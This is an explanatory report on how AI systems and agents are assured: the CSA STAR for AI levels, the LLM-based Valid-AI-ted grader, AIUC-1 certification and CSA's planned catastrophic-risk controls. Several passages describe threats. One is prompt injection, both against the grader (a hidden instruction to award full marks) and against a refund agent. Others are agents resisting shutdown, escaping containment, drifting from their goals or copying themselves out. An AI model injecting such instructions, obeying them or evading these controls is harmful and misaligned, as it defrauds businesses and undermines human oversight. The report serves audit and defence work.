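The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows a firm to answer "yes" for a control that still has minor gaps, provided it documents the gaps with a plan and a target date for closing them. For example, the model developer could answer yes to the question on integrity checks and add that three older models will get their hashes in March. The rule is reasonable, since few firms have every control complete on any given day, and a firm that had to answer no might prefer not to disclose the gap. But a buyer who only counts the yes answers will miss these gaps.

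The Alliance also tells firms to specify which parts of each relevant control are their responsibility and which are the customer's. The vendor might state that it limits refunds to 100 dollars by default and that the shop is responsible for any higher limit it sets.

### What Valid-AI-ted reads

*Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks* (Knowles, 2025) reported that self-assessments vary in quality and that customers have to interpret them. Some firms explain each control at length, while others write a line. To address this, the Alliance created Valid-AI-ted, a service that uses a large language model to grade the questionnaire. The Alliance launched it for the cloud questionnaire in June 2025 and extended it to the AI-CAIQ that November.

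The service grades each question and each domain. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reports that the cloud version uses a standard scoring model based on the implementation guidance for the Alliance's cloud matrix. For the AI version, a pass means that the self-assessment meets the Alliance's benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Those benchmarks come from the AICM's implementation and auditing guidelines.

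A firm that passes gets a badge on its registry entry. The detailed grades go privately to the firm, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Names Google Cloud as First Company to Be Valid-AI-ted*. A firm that fails can improve its answers and try again. Under the 2025 launch terms, Alliance members could resubmit without limit and other firms up to ten times.

The language model grades the firm's written self-assessment, including any evidence the firm describes in it, but does not inspect the firm's servers. Reavis called the service a "quality check". His long-term goal was a registry that continuously collects evidence from system settings and audit logs and uses Valid-AI-ted to assess it.

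A competent grader will mark down a model developer that answers the question on integrity checks with "Yes, we follow industry best practice." A developer that does run the checks might name its algorithm, say where it keeps the hashes and explain who compares them each month. But another developer could copy that answer from the public registry without ever having computed a hash, and the grader could not tell which of the two runs the checks.

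Firms can resubmit after receiving feedback on each question. The feedback may alert a firm to a control it lacks, which it could then put in place, but the firm could also improve its answer without adding the control. A firm that passes on its tenth attempt gets the same badge as one that passes on its first. Reavis planned to share the detailed scoring rubric with companies that sell compliance software, whose products could help clients write answers that pass. A dishonest firm could also try prompt injection on the grader by submitting an answer that contains a hidden instruction to award full marks.

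Valid-AI-ted should still be compared with the usual alternative at Level 1, which is no review at all, rather than with a full audit. Reavis says it gives firms feedback within minutes, whereas they waited weeks for manual spot checks. An automated grader can check all 320 answers in every submission by the same rules, so buyers should at least see fewer one-line answers.

### Level 2: four ways to add an auditor

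At Level 2, an outside assessor examines the firm against the matrix during an audit the firm may need anyway. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists four routes.

| Route | Who assesses the firm | Why a firm might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 plus the AICM | Certification body | It already has this certificate and does not want to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 as well |
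| ISO/IEC 42001 plus the AICM | Certification body | It has an AI management system and wants to show that specific controls are in place |
| Both ISO standards plus the AICM | Certification body | It works in a heavily regulated industry and wants the broadest package |
| SOC 2 plus the AICM | Accounting firm | Its customers are used to reading SOC 2 reports |

The Cloud Security Alliance says the firm must also submit an AI-CAIQ that has passed Valid-AI-ted, whichever route it takes. The public answers therefore remain available alongside the auditor's conclusion.

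The AI Controls Matrix gives auditors a list of AI threats, which ISO/IEC 27001 lacks, and gives accountants an AI baseline, which SOC 2 lacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's cloud programme already extends SOC 2 similarly, by having accountants combine the AICPA's criteria with the Cloud Controls Matrix. The Alliance removes a firm's listing from that programme after a year unless the firm updates it.

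Two firms at Level 2 may have gone through different audits. A vendor that took the ISO/IEC 27001 route did not have to carry out the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A buyer who cares about a particular control, such as the integrity check, will learn most from a SOC 2 report, as long as it lists the accountant's tests.

### How Level 2 changed

Level 2 was much weaker when it opened on 20 November 2025. A firm had to submit to the registry itself an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body, a completed AI-CAIQ and a pass from Valid-AI-ted. The certification body had audited the firm's management of AI, and a language model had graded the firm's answers about the matrix, but no human assessor had to check whether those answers were true. A developer could have reached Level 2 while falsely claiming to compare hashes every month, unless its ISO auditor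 happened to check.

The Alliance was fairly open about this. It called the designation an "initial version" that recognised firms that "demonstrate a commitment to AI security", and told them to expect more demanding requirements. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, was one of the first two firms to qualify. Its chief trust and security officer went further in the Alliance's press release, citing "independently validated assurance" of how the company manages AI. That description fitted the ISO certificate but not the answers about the matrix, which no independent person had to verify.

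The Cloud Security Alliance anticipated other routes to Level 2 from the start. Its October *STAR for AI FAQ* (2025) names ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 as well as ISO/IEC 42001. But in February 2026 the Alliance still defined Level 2 as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a machine-graded questionnaire.

In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) changed the rules so that certification bodies must assess the matrix itself as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, or a combined one. The requirements supplement ISO/IEC 42006 and its counterpart for information security, which already govern how certifiers do those audits. An outside auditor now compares the developer's practice with objectives such as the integrity check, so the designation rests on much stronger evidence than it did four months earlier.

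It is unclear how the change affects firms that qualified under the first version. The Alliance does not mention them in its summaries of the new requirements and the later submission guide. An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, so a firm that reached Level 2 in November 2025 could still hold the underlying certificate in 2028 without anyone having audited it against the matrix. A buyer should check the date of a Level 2 listing and ask the firm which rules applied.

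The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026), which has an October 2026 release date, covers Level 2 certification. Its main requirement is that the auditor responsible for the certification audit make the submission. Firms can no longer submit their own certificates, which makes it harder to list one that is forged or out of date. The guide also explains how to keep a listing current. It does not cover Level 1 or the SOC 2 route, where firms file their own self-assessments and attestations on the Alliance's submission page, *Submit to the STAR Registry*.

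### Who is in the registry

Reavis counted the 4,000 assessments before STAR for AI existed, so they don't measure its take-up. The firms that the Alliance has named are better evidence, though incomplete. By the launch in October 2025, Anthropic, which develops models, Sierra, which sells customer service agents, and Zendesk had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). A month later, Microsoft and Zendesk became the first firms at Level 2, under the original rules.

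Smaller firms also use the registry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Critical AI* (2026) includes an AI-CAIQ from an Australian software provider that joined in February 2026. An AI-CAIQ may matter more to this kind of company than to Microsoft, because few buyers have heard of the company and it may not be able to afford an audit.

A well-known company can be in the registry without taking part in STAR for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) shows a cloud questionnaire, listed since April 2024, that covers OpenAI's API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. The questionnaire follows the Cloud Controls Matrix, which has no Model Security domain, so a buyer who wants to know how OpenAI protects its models from poisoned data would need a different document.

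The Alliance also displays certificates issued by other organisations, including ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The issuers remain responsible for these certificates. A firm's entry may therefore show an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even though the firm has not reached Level 2 of STAR for AI, which currently also requires an audit against the matrix. The Alliance has also added a specification for controlling agents while they run.

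### What public answers are worth

The public registry lets buyers compare vendors' answers. A shop choosing between two support agents can read both vendors' answers to the same 320 questions before contacting either. SecurityBrief UK describes the registry as a single place where procurement teams can review a supplier. Without it, each shop would send each vendor its own questionnaire, and the answers would be hard to compare.

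The shop can also compare firms in the same supply chain, which is difficult with certificates. Suppose the developer, the vendor and the cloud host have all published an AI-CAIQ. The developer says that its model resists many planted instructions but that application providers should filter what they send to it. The vendor says that it relies on the developer's safeguards. Both answers are honest, and either would look adequate alone, but by comparing them the shop can see that nobody filters the shoppers' complaints. It can do this without an auditor, and it would probably not discover the gap from three valid certificates with different scopes.

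Publication also puts some pressure on firms to be truthful, but outsiders can dispute a false answer only if they read it and know what the firm does internally. Few would know whether a developer really compares its hashes every month, and a firm that is careless about integrity checks may honestly believe it makes those comparisons.

Publishing answers in the registry also creates a security risk, because attackers can read them. A vendor that explains exactly how it filters planted instructions helps anyone who wants to get around the filter, and its lawyers may also prefer short answers. Valid-AI-ted, however, rewards complete answers. A firm can respond by describing its policies at length and its technical defences briefly, which may earn a good grade but leaves the buyer without the details that matter most for an AI agent. A SOC 2 report can contain more detail because it goes to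 a restricted group of readers.

The buyer also sees less of the grading than the firm does. Reavis expected procurement teams to filter the registry by score, and he promised benchmarks, including typical scores in each domain and the controls where firms are commonly weak. But the Alliance was sending the detailed grades only to the firm, so a buyer can't tell from a badge whether the firm did well on Model Security or made up for poor answers there with good ones on data centres. Publishing the grades for each domain would help buyers, but it would also give firms more reason to tailor their answers to the grader.

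A buyer can get round some of this by using the published answers to decide what to ask for. If the developer answered yes to the question on integrity checks, the buyer can request the records of its last three comparisons. A developer that runs these checks could send the records the same day.

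## How are AI agents certified?

AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, tests an agent's behaviour as well as its vendor's controls. Its testers try to make the agent misbehave, which an auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 does not have to do. Buyers need evidence about behaviour because records of hash comparisons can show that nobody has altered the model behind a customer support agent, but not what the agent does with a shop's payment account.

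### What an agent adds to the audit

An auditor of ordinary software checks which employees can reach which data. With an AI agent, the auditor also has to check whose access it uses. If an AI support agent logs in to the payment service with an engineer's account, it can do everything the engineer can do. The payment records will also list the agent's refunds under the engineer's name, so nobody can later tell the agent's actions from the engineer's. The agent should have its own identity, with permission to issue refunds and little else.

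Tool calls are harder to check. When the agent issues a refund, the language model writes the request, including the order number and the amount, and the vendor's software passes it to the payment service. AWS warns in its guidance on agents that attackers can use these values to carry planted instructions. It also warns against keeping the register of approved tools only as a document. The register limits the agent only if software between the agent and its tools enforces it. Without that enforcement, an auditor could find the register complete and up to date while the agent used tools that nobody had reviewed.

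Agents can also delegate tasks. If the support agent asks a second agent to trace a parcel, and the second agent automatically receives the same permissions, it can also issue refunds, although nobody decided that it should. The auditor then has to follow permissions through a chain of programs that may belong to different companies.

Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. A shop can apologise for a wrong answer, but it may never recover money its agent has sent to a fraudster. Agents also act quickly, so one that is stuck in a loop or following an attacker's instructions can do a lot of damage before a person responds. For this reason, AWS criticises firms that treat limits on the number of tool calls only as a way to save money.

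After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent did and why. Many models display an account of their reasoning, but it may not match the steps the model actually took. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns AIUC-1, made a submission in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission, *Response to Consultation*, advises against relying on these accounts and recommends keeping records of inputs, tool calls, permissions used, human approvals and results, all of which an auditor can verify.

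### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC is a startup that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. When it launched in July 2025, its founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand to create confidence around AI adoption". The 15 July 2026 release of its standard has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach, by task and role |
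| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authorised privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs and answers outside the agent's purpose |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of the agent's activity |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC decides which requirements apply to an agent based on its capabilities, architecture and use, and makes some of them optional. Each requirement also separates what a firm should do from what it may do.

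Some safeguards that a buyer might assume every certified agent has are optional. Vendors can choose whether to flag high-risk outputs for human review, let users pause or stop the agent while it works, and require human approval for sensitive tool calls. This flexibility makes sense because an agent that only looks up opening hours hardly needs a person to approve its work. But a shop buying a refund agent can't tell from the certificate which options the vendor chose.

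To have an agent certified under AIUC-1, the vendor hires an auditor that AIUC has accredited. *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, by the provisionally accredited firm Sensiba, describes the process. The auditor and the vendor first define the agent to be assessed. The auditor then reviews operational, legal and technical evidence, which according to Sensiba includes production code, configuration and logs. Next, testers attack the agent, for example by planting instructions or trying to extract data. The auditor sends a report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a certified vendor of customer service agents.

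AIUC runs the tests itself. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says it collects evidence, reports and guides clients through certification, while AIUC evaluates and certifies the agent.

The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC retests the agent at least every three months. If the model developer releases a new version in February, AIUC should have retested the agent with it by May, whereas a yearly ISO audit might not happen until November.

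A vendor that fails a test can still be certified. Sensiba says vendors should fix gaps in their evidence before testing begins and weaknesses in the agent before certification. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps vendors close gaps before it tests them. This probably makes agents safer, because vendors repair faults they might otherwise have missed. It also means a certificate looks the same whether the agent resisted nearly every attack from the start or needed weeks of repairs.

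### One requirement, from text to test

Requirement D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls", requires a vendor to stop its agent from taking unauthorised actions through tools, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond its intended scope. D004 requires outside experts to test this at least every three months. AIUC illustrated both requirements for the Financial Stability Board with a refund agent. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented vendor.

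| Evidence | What AIUC-1 calls for | What the vendor might show |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that authorise and validate tool calls | The agent can refund only orders that belong to the shopper in the conversation |
| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits | At most 100 dollars per refund and 1,000 dollars a day for each shop |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | The log of every refund request in March |
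| D003.4 (optional) | Human approval for sensitive actions | Nothing, because the vendor did not choose it |
| D004.1 | An outside test of tool calls | A report on attempts to obtain unauthorised refunds |

The daily limit reduces the loss from the attack in which a planted instruction produced forty refunds of 99 dollars. Without a daily limit, the shop loses 3,960 dollars. With a limit of 1,000 dollars, the software allows ten refunds, worth 990 dollars, and blocks the eleventh. The limit works even if the attacker has completely fooled the model, because it does not depend on the model's judgement.

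The auditor can check the limit in the settings and search the log for any day when refunds exceeded 1,000 dollars. However, AIUC-1 does not prescribe an amount, so a daily limit of 50,000 dollars also counts as a transaction limit, even though refunds could bankrupt a small shop before the agent reached it.

The test then shows whether the safeguards work under attack. A tester might plant 200 different instructions in complaints and find that the agent tries to obey six of them. The software blocks five because they concern other shoppers' orders, but the sixth succeeds because it asks for a second refund on the shopper's own order. The vendor adds a check for earlier refunds, and the tester tries again. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces an earlier version of the requirement, the test is mandatory, and the report must include the risks tested,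 the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs.

That report would tell a buyer far more than a policy on tool use alone. But D004 sets no minimum number of attempts or maximum number of successful attacks. The tester bases the scope on a list of risks, which the vendor must draw up under another requirement. If the vendor leaves out repeated refunds, the tester may concentrate on something else. AIUC's own stock of attacks, which Schellman describes as thousands of scenarios derived from real incidents, offers some protection against such omissions.

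Other requirements rest on much weaker evidence. For the two requirements in the society domain, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results, which the vendor only has to collect.

### What changed in 2026

AIUC revises the standard every quarter and publishes a log of the changes. That pace is an advantage over ISO and the AICPA because it lets AIUC respond to new kinds of attack within months.

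The January 2026 revision of AIUC-1 clarified existing requirements and introduced controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, an AI security testing company. The current text includes a spoken notice at the start of a call that the caller is dealing with an AI. In the first quarter, AIUC merged two requirements into others, which is why the numbering has gaps.

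According to *AIUC-1*, a page on the anonymous wiki ai-era.pages.dev, the second revision of the year concerned permissions, third-party risk and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used method of connecting agents to tools. The July text contains many such controls. A vendor should verify who is calling its agent's interfaces and encrypt the traffic. It may also watch for changes to a tool's definition after approving the tool. This is sensible because a supplier could submit a harmless tool for approval and alter it later.

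By July the standard also covered coding agents, which write and change software. Lovable, whose product builds applications from a user's description, argues that these agents need separate controls because a flaw in running code exposes real users' data. A vendor of a coding agent should keep passwords and access keys out of the code the agent writes, and guard against risky dependencies, for example by checking that any software package the agent recommends exists. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it. Lovable scheduled its audit for summer 2026.

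The new text is less demanding than its length suggests. AIUC lists the following among the things a vendor may do:

- give each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify;
- prevent an agent from silently inheriting the permissions of the agent that called it;
- record the full chain of an agent's actions, including work it delegates;
- make logs tamper-evident.

These safeguards deal most directly with identity and delegation. A week after the July release, AIUC went further and proposed to the Financial Stability Board, as an objective, that every agent under assessment have "a unique, attributable identity". Yet a vendor can hold AIUC's certificate without showing the auditor the verifiable identities that AIUC's standard describes. AIUC may be waiting for the technology to mature before requiring them, which would be reasonable, but until then buyers have to ask about them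 separately.

Frequent revision also makes certificates harder to compare. Releases are scheduled quarterly, and another was due in October 2026, so two vendors certified six months apart may have met noticeably different requirements. To compare their certificates, a buyer needs to know the date of the release each vendor was certified against.

### What certified firms publish

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, obtained its AIUC-1 certificate in March 2026 after tests on "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios", according to ai-era.pages.dev. AIUC-1 has six requirements for outside testing, which cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's purpose, risks specific to the customer, invented facts and tool calls. If the testers spread 2,000 scenarios evenly over the six, about 330 would concern tool calls. Even if the agent passed all 330,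 the statistical conclusions a buyer could draw would depend on how the testers chose the scenarios.

The number of failures matters more than the number of tests. An agent that failed 3 of 2,000 scenarios before repairs is very different from one that failed 600. A buyer would also want to know whether the failures were rude answers or unauthorised payments.

An AIUC-1 entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry can contain very little information. Alpharun, for example, sells an AI system that coaches sales staff. *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) describes the company in one line, names version 1.0 of the standard and gives 21 July 2025 as the date the certificate was created or renewed. It does not identify the model, tools or data that the audit covered, or report any test counts or failures. A one-year certificate from that date would have expired in July 2026, so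 a buyer who found the entry later would have to ask Alpharun for a newer certificate.

Firms have understandable reasons for not publishing failures. A list of successful attacks would help attackers if the repairs were incomplete, and a vendor that disclosed 40 failures would look worse than a competitor that disclosed none. AIUC could reduce the second problem by publishing the same few figures for every certified agent, such as the share of attacks that succeeded in the first round and in the latest one.

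### The vendor chooses the agent

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and what tools, data flows and setting that agent has.

The support agent's vendor might sell one version that answers questions about deliveries and another that can also issue refunds. The vendor could submit the simpler version, pass easily and announce that its "support agent" is certified. A shop that buys the refund version would then be relying on tests of a different product. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that if the report refers only to "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

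AIUC broadly accepts the principle behind this advice. It told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment should define the complete system, including models, instructions, tools, permissions and points of human approval. It also proposed definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic system" for the Board's glossary. Adding similar definitions to AIUC-1 would partly answer Zeltser's criticism, although a vendor with several agents could still choose which to submit.

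Even a well-defined scope does not cover what the customer does with the agent. For example, a vendor may certify an agent with a $100 refund limit, and a shop that uses it may then raise the limit to $1,000 and connect the agent to its customer database. AIUC acknowledges that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular customer has configured and controlled the system properly. It recommends that customers reassess their deployments after a material change, such as a change to the model, tools, permissions or transaction limits.

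### One company in several roles

Zeltser regards AIUC's commercial position as a more serious problem than scope. The table compares it with AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

| Role | AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Accredits the auditors | ANAB | AIUC |
| Reviews the controls | Schellman | An accredited auditor, such as Schellman or Sensiba |
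| Attacks the system | Nobody has to | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | Schellman | AIUC |
| Sells related insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more vendors take part, so it has a reason to keep the requirements achievable. It would face an awkward choice if a well-known customer's agent did badly in a test, because it designed the test, judges the result and hopes to sell the customer an insurance policy. The auditor offers only partial protection because it depends on AIUC for its accreditation and on the vendor for its fee, and it does not run the attacks.

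Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings. A rating agency earns its fee from the company whose bonds it grades, and this helped to make grades too generous in the years leading up to the crash of 2008. AIUC invites the comparison, since TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, describes the standard as modelled partly on Moody's, one of those agencies.

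AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents. Kvist described the certificate and the insurance as a pair in *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview published by the law firm Orrick. He told Fortune that insurance is important because it "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Rating agencies did not have to pay investors when bonds with good ratings failed. If AIUC had to pay when a certified agent failed, it would have a much stronger reason to be strict than the agencies had.

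The reply therefore depends on who pays the claims, and the available evidence points mainly to companies other than AIUC. In February 2026 AIUC arranged a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. The policy covers data leakage and financial loss from hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes invent. According to TBPN Digest, traditional insurers backed the policy. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* names Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors take on insurance risks. Mindgard reports that AIUC earns commission on the policies it places with an insurer, plus a contingent commission, which in insurance normally depends on how profitable those policies turn out to be.

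In an invented example of such terms, AIUC places policies with one insurer, and the vendors pay 10 million dollars in premiums. AIUC receives 1.5 million dollars in commission and will receive another 500,000 if claims stay low. Several certified agents then fail badly, and the insurer pays 12 million dollars in claims. AIUC keeps its 1.5 million but does not receive the extra 500,000.

On these terms, the founders are right that claims would cost AIUC money, but AIUC would bear only a small part of the loss. The insurer might also end the partnership, and buyers would trust the certificate less. These are serious threats to a young company, but Moody's also had a reputation to lose. The exact division of losses depends on AIUC's contracts with its insurers, and AIUC could support its case most simply by publishing the relevant terms.

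The insurers may provide a better check than AIUC itself, because a company that expects to pay claims has good reason to ask for the test results, including the failures, and to refuse cover when they look poor. This incentive is strongest when the vendor buys a policy that covers the harm in question. If a vendor takes the certificate without insurance, no insurer risks a loss. Even with a policy like ElevenLabs', it might be unclear whether a refund prompted by a planted instruction counted as a hallucination.

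In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed "a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance" but did not mention in that statement that it also sells insurance. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This risk applies to AIUC-1 because one company tests every agent. If its testers overlook a type of attack, they may overlook it in all the agents they certify.

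AIUC could hand over some of its roles without giving up the standard. Independent laboratories could run the attacks, and an outside body could accredit the auditors. The AICPA would be a plausible choice to accredit them, since it has long experience of overseeing accountants and is already AIUC's partner on AI certification. More auditors are entering the market, and the British certifier BSI now promotes the scheme too, in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. This will give vendors more choice, but it will not make the testing independent of AIUC.

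Despite these objections, Zeltser considers the AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. He suggests that buyers ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and check whether the vendor also holds ISO/IEC 42001.

### Two specifications for controlling agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation holds two specifications that describe how to control agents in operation. Engineers can use them to build the safeguards that a scheme such as AIUC-1 examines.

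Autonomous Action Runtime Management specifies a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint intercepts each action before it takes effect and compares it with the firm's policy and the agent's earlier actions in the session. It can then allow, block or change the action, or hold it for a person to decide. It also keeps a tamper-evident record of each decision. The session history would help with the forty refunds, because each 99-dollar refund looks harmless on its own.

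The Agentic Trust Framework applies "zero trust" to a firm's AI agents. Zero trust is the security principle that no person or program gets access merely because it is already inside the network. The framework covers an agent's identity, its behaviour, the data it receives and sends, the systems it can reach, and the firm's response if it goes wrong. Agents gain autonomy in four stages, named after career levels from intern to principal. A customer support agent might begin by only reading complaints, then propose refunds for staff to approve, and later issue small refunds by itself and notify staff afterwards. The firm promotes an agent only after it has performed well enough at its current stage.

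Neither specification is among the four routes to Level 2 of STAR for AI, so a Level 2 listing does not certify that a vendor follows either one. Unless the vendor can name an outside assessor and produce the report, its claim to follow them is a self-assessment. An AIUC-1 auditor could still use the checkpoint's records, because they would show every refund the agent attempted, whether or not it went through.

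## How could controls against catastrophic AI risk be audited?

People who work on AI safety use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of irreversible harm to society as a whole. A faulty refund agent may ruin a shop, but it harms only the shop and its customers. Catastrophic harm might occur if people could no longer oversee or stop a very capable system, or if a hostile state stole one. The risk lies mainly with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Existing schemes hardly cover it. AIUC-1 does mention weapons of mass destruction, but it relies mainly on the model developer's own tests for that risk.

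An auditor can check whether a refund limit works by sampling a year of refunds, but there are no AI catastrophes to sample, and nobody would stage one as a test. The auditor can only examine the safeguards that should prevent a catastrophe or cut it short, and estimate how they would perform in conditions that have not yet occurred.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Cloud Security Alliance is writing a set of controls for catastrophic AI risks, which will extend its AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI programme. It set out the plan in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* on 29 April 2026. The project has to identify the existing objectives that matter most for catastrophic risk, write new controls where there are gaps, and specify the evidence and tests that an independent assessor should use.

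The Alliance argues that many existing controls are too abstract to validate, too static to capture what a system does while it runs, or too narrow to deal with systemic failures. This criticism also applies to parts of the Alliance's own matrix, because an auditor can complete every step for model integrity checks without computing a hash. The Alliance wants the annex to contain controls that assessors can test in real environments. The table matches the kinds of control the Alliance has named with its examples of tests.

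| Kind of control | Purpose | What an assessor might test |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomy | Leave certain decisions to a person | Whether the system can get around the required human approval |
| Tool governance | Restrict the tools and actions available to the system | Whether a checkpoint blocks unsafe actions when the system tries to extend its powers |
| Containment | Keep the system inside a set environment | Whether the barriers hold reliably |
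| Shutdown and rollback | Stop the system and restore an earlier state | Whether both work under pressure |

The evidence would include logs from running systems, adversarial test results and records of incident drills. The Alliance also wants assessors to check whether a firm can detect "emergent behavior" (behaviour that nobody designed into the system), which is much harder than testing a shutdown switch.

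Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the project's own page, names Coefficient Giving as its "founding benefactor". The Alliance describes Coefficient Giving in Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) as a philanthropic organisation that supports long-term work on AI safety. The grant means the project does not depend on fees from the firms it writes controls for. However, the Alliance plans to list the results in its own registry, so it still has an interest in controls that firms are willing to adopt.

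A group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is writing the controls. Two of the Alliance's officers, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, lead the project. Qualified experts can apply to join the group, as can members of an advisory committee at the CSAI Foundation, the Alliance's AI non-profit. The mix is sensible because a security engineer knows how to write a control that an auditor can check, but may not know how an AI system could evade it, and an AI safety researcher may have the opposite problem.

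### April's timetable and August's

The April announcement divided the work into four phases with dates.

| Dates | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Describe high-risk scenarios; write the controls and evidence requirements |
| October to December 2026 | Develop the test methods |
| January to June 2027 | Run pilot assessments with AI developers, other companies and cloud providers; train assessors |
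| July to December 2027 | Publish registry entries, comparisons between firms and a report on the state of the controls |

On 5 August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the project again, this time with three phases and no dates. The first phase develops the controls, the second brings together the expert group to write and stress-test them, and the third tests them in pilot audits. The August announcement does not mention registry entries, training for assessors or the final report.

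The missing dates do not prove a delay, since the project page still schedules pilot audits for 2027 and completion for December 2027. But the page gives 2026–2027 as the period for writing the controls, whereas the April plan had the wording finished by September 2026. The Alliance seems to have given itself more time to write while keeping the same deadline, which leaves less time to correct the controls after the pilots. This may have some benefit, because anyone still writing during the pilots can fix a control as soon as an auditor finds it unusable.

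The Alliance does not appear to have published any official control text by early December 2026. Virtualization Review noted in the spring that the announcement contained none. The expert group may well have a private draft. In its August announcement, the Alliance listed two of its other research reports as open for peer review. Opening the annex to peer review too would let developers and critics object before the first pilot.

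Organisations volunteer for the pilots, and a firm that volunteers for an audit of its shutdown procedures probably has good ones. The pilots can show whether auditors can apply the controls, but they will provide little evidence of how a typical developer would do.

### A stop button and a drifting goal

A draft by Cloud Security Alliance Labs, dated 27 March 2026, shows how such controls might read. It is not the expert group's text, and the group did not convene until June. One requirement in the draft calls for a full stop within sixty seconds, while another calls for the detection of "goal drift", a gradual change in what an AI system is trying to achieve.

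An auditor can test a shutdown control by timing it. Suppose a developer runs 400 copies of a research agent in two data centres. The auditor picks a time without warning and has an engineer give the stop command. After 41 seconds, 397 copies have stopped. The other three run for another six minutes because each had started a long calculation on a separate group of machines. The developer fails regardless of the auditor's opinion of its managers, and its engineers know exactly what to repair.

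Even this requirement needs careful wording. The sixty seconds could start when a person notices the problem or when someone presses the button, and hours might pass between the two. "Full stop" has to include any work the agent has handed to other programs, and even a full stop does not undo what the agent has already done. The test conditions also matter, because successful drills with an agent that does not try to stay running would not show that the switch works on one that resists.

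Goal drift has no obvious equivalent of the clock, because people have to infer a system's goal from its behaviour, and they may disagree. If a research agent starts running twice as many checks as its instructions require, one engineer may call this drift and another thoroughness. The developer could show the auditor a drift score of 0.12 and an alarm set at 0.30, but the developer chose both the formula for the score and the alarm level. The auditor could confirm that the detector exists and that staff respond to its alarms, but not that it detects drift.

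A narrower requirement would give developers a test that they clearly pass or fail. For example, the auditor might take 500 copies of the agent, secretly give 50 of them a different goal, and require the detector to find at least 45 with no more than ten false alarms. But this test is checkable partly because the auditor planted the goals. The requirement was prompted by the danger that an agent's goal changes by itself during months of training, and such a change might leave quite different traces.

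### Seven experts and a median

The Labs draft also has a rule on what qualifies, based on the median scores of a panel of at least seven experts.

Suppose a panel is considering a control meant to stop AI agents from copying themselves to outside computers. Each expert gives it two scores from 1 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how much the control would reduce that harm. The control qualifies if the median for each score is at least 7. The criteria, scale and pass mark are invented for this example.

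| Expert | Severity of the harm | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 8 |
| F | 4 | 9 |
| G | 3 | 9 |
| **Median** | **7** | **8** |

The control qualifies, even though D is the only expert who gave it at least 7 on both criteria. A, B and C think the danger is grave but doubt that the control would help, while E, F and G think the control would work well but are not very worried about the danger. If the panel had voted on whether the control met both conditions, the control would have lost six to one.

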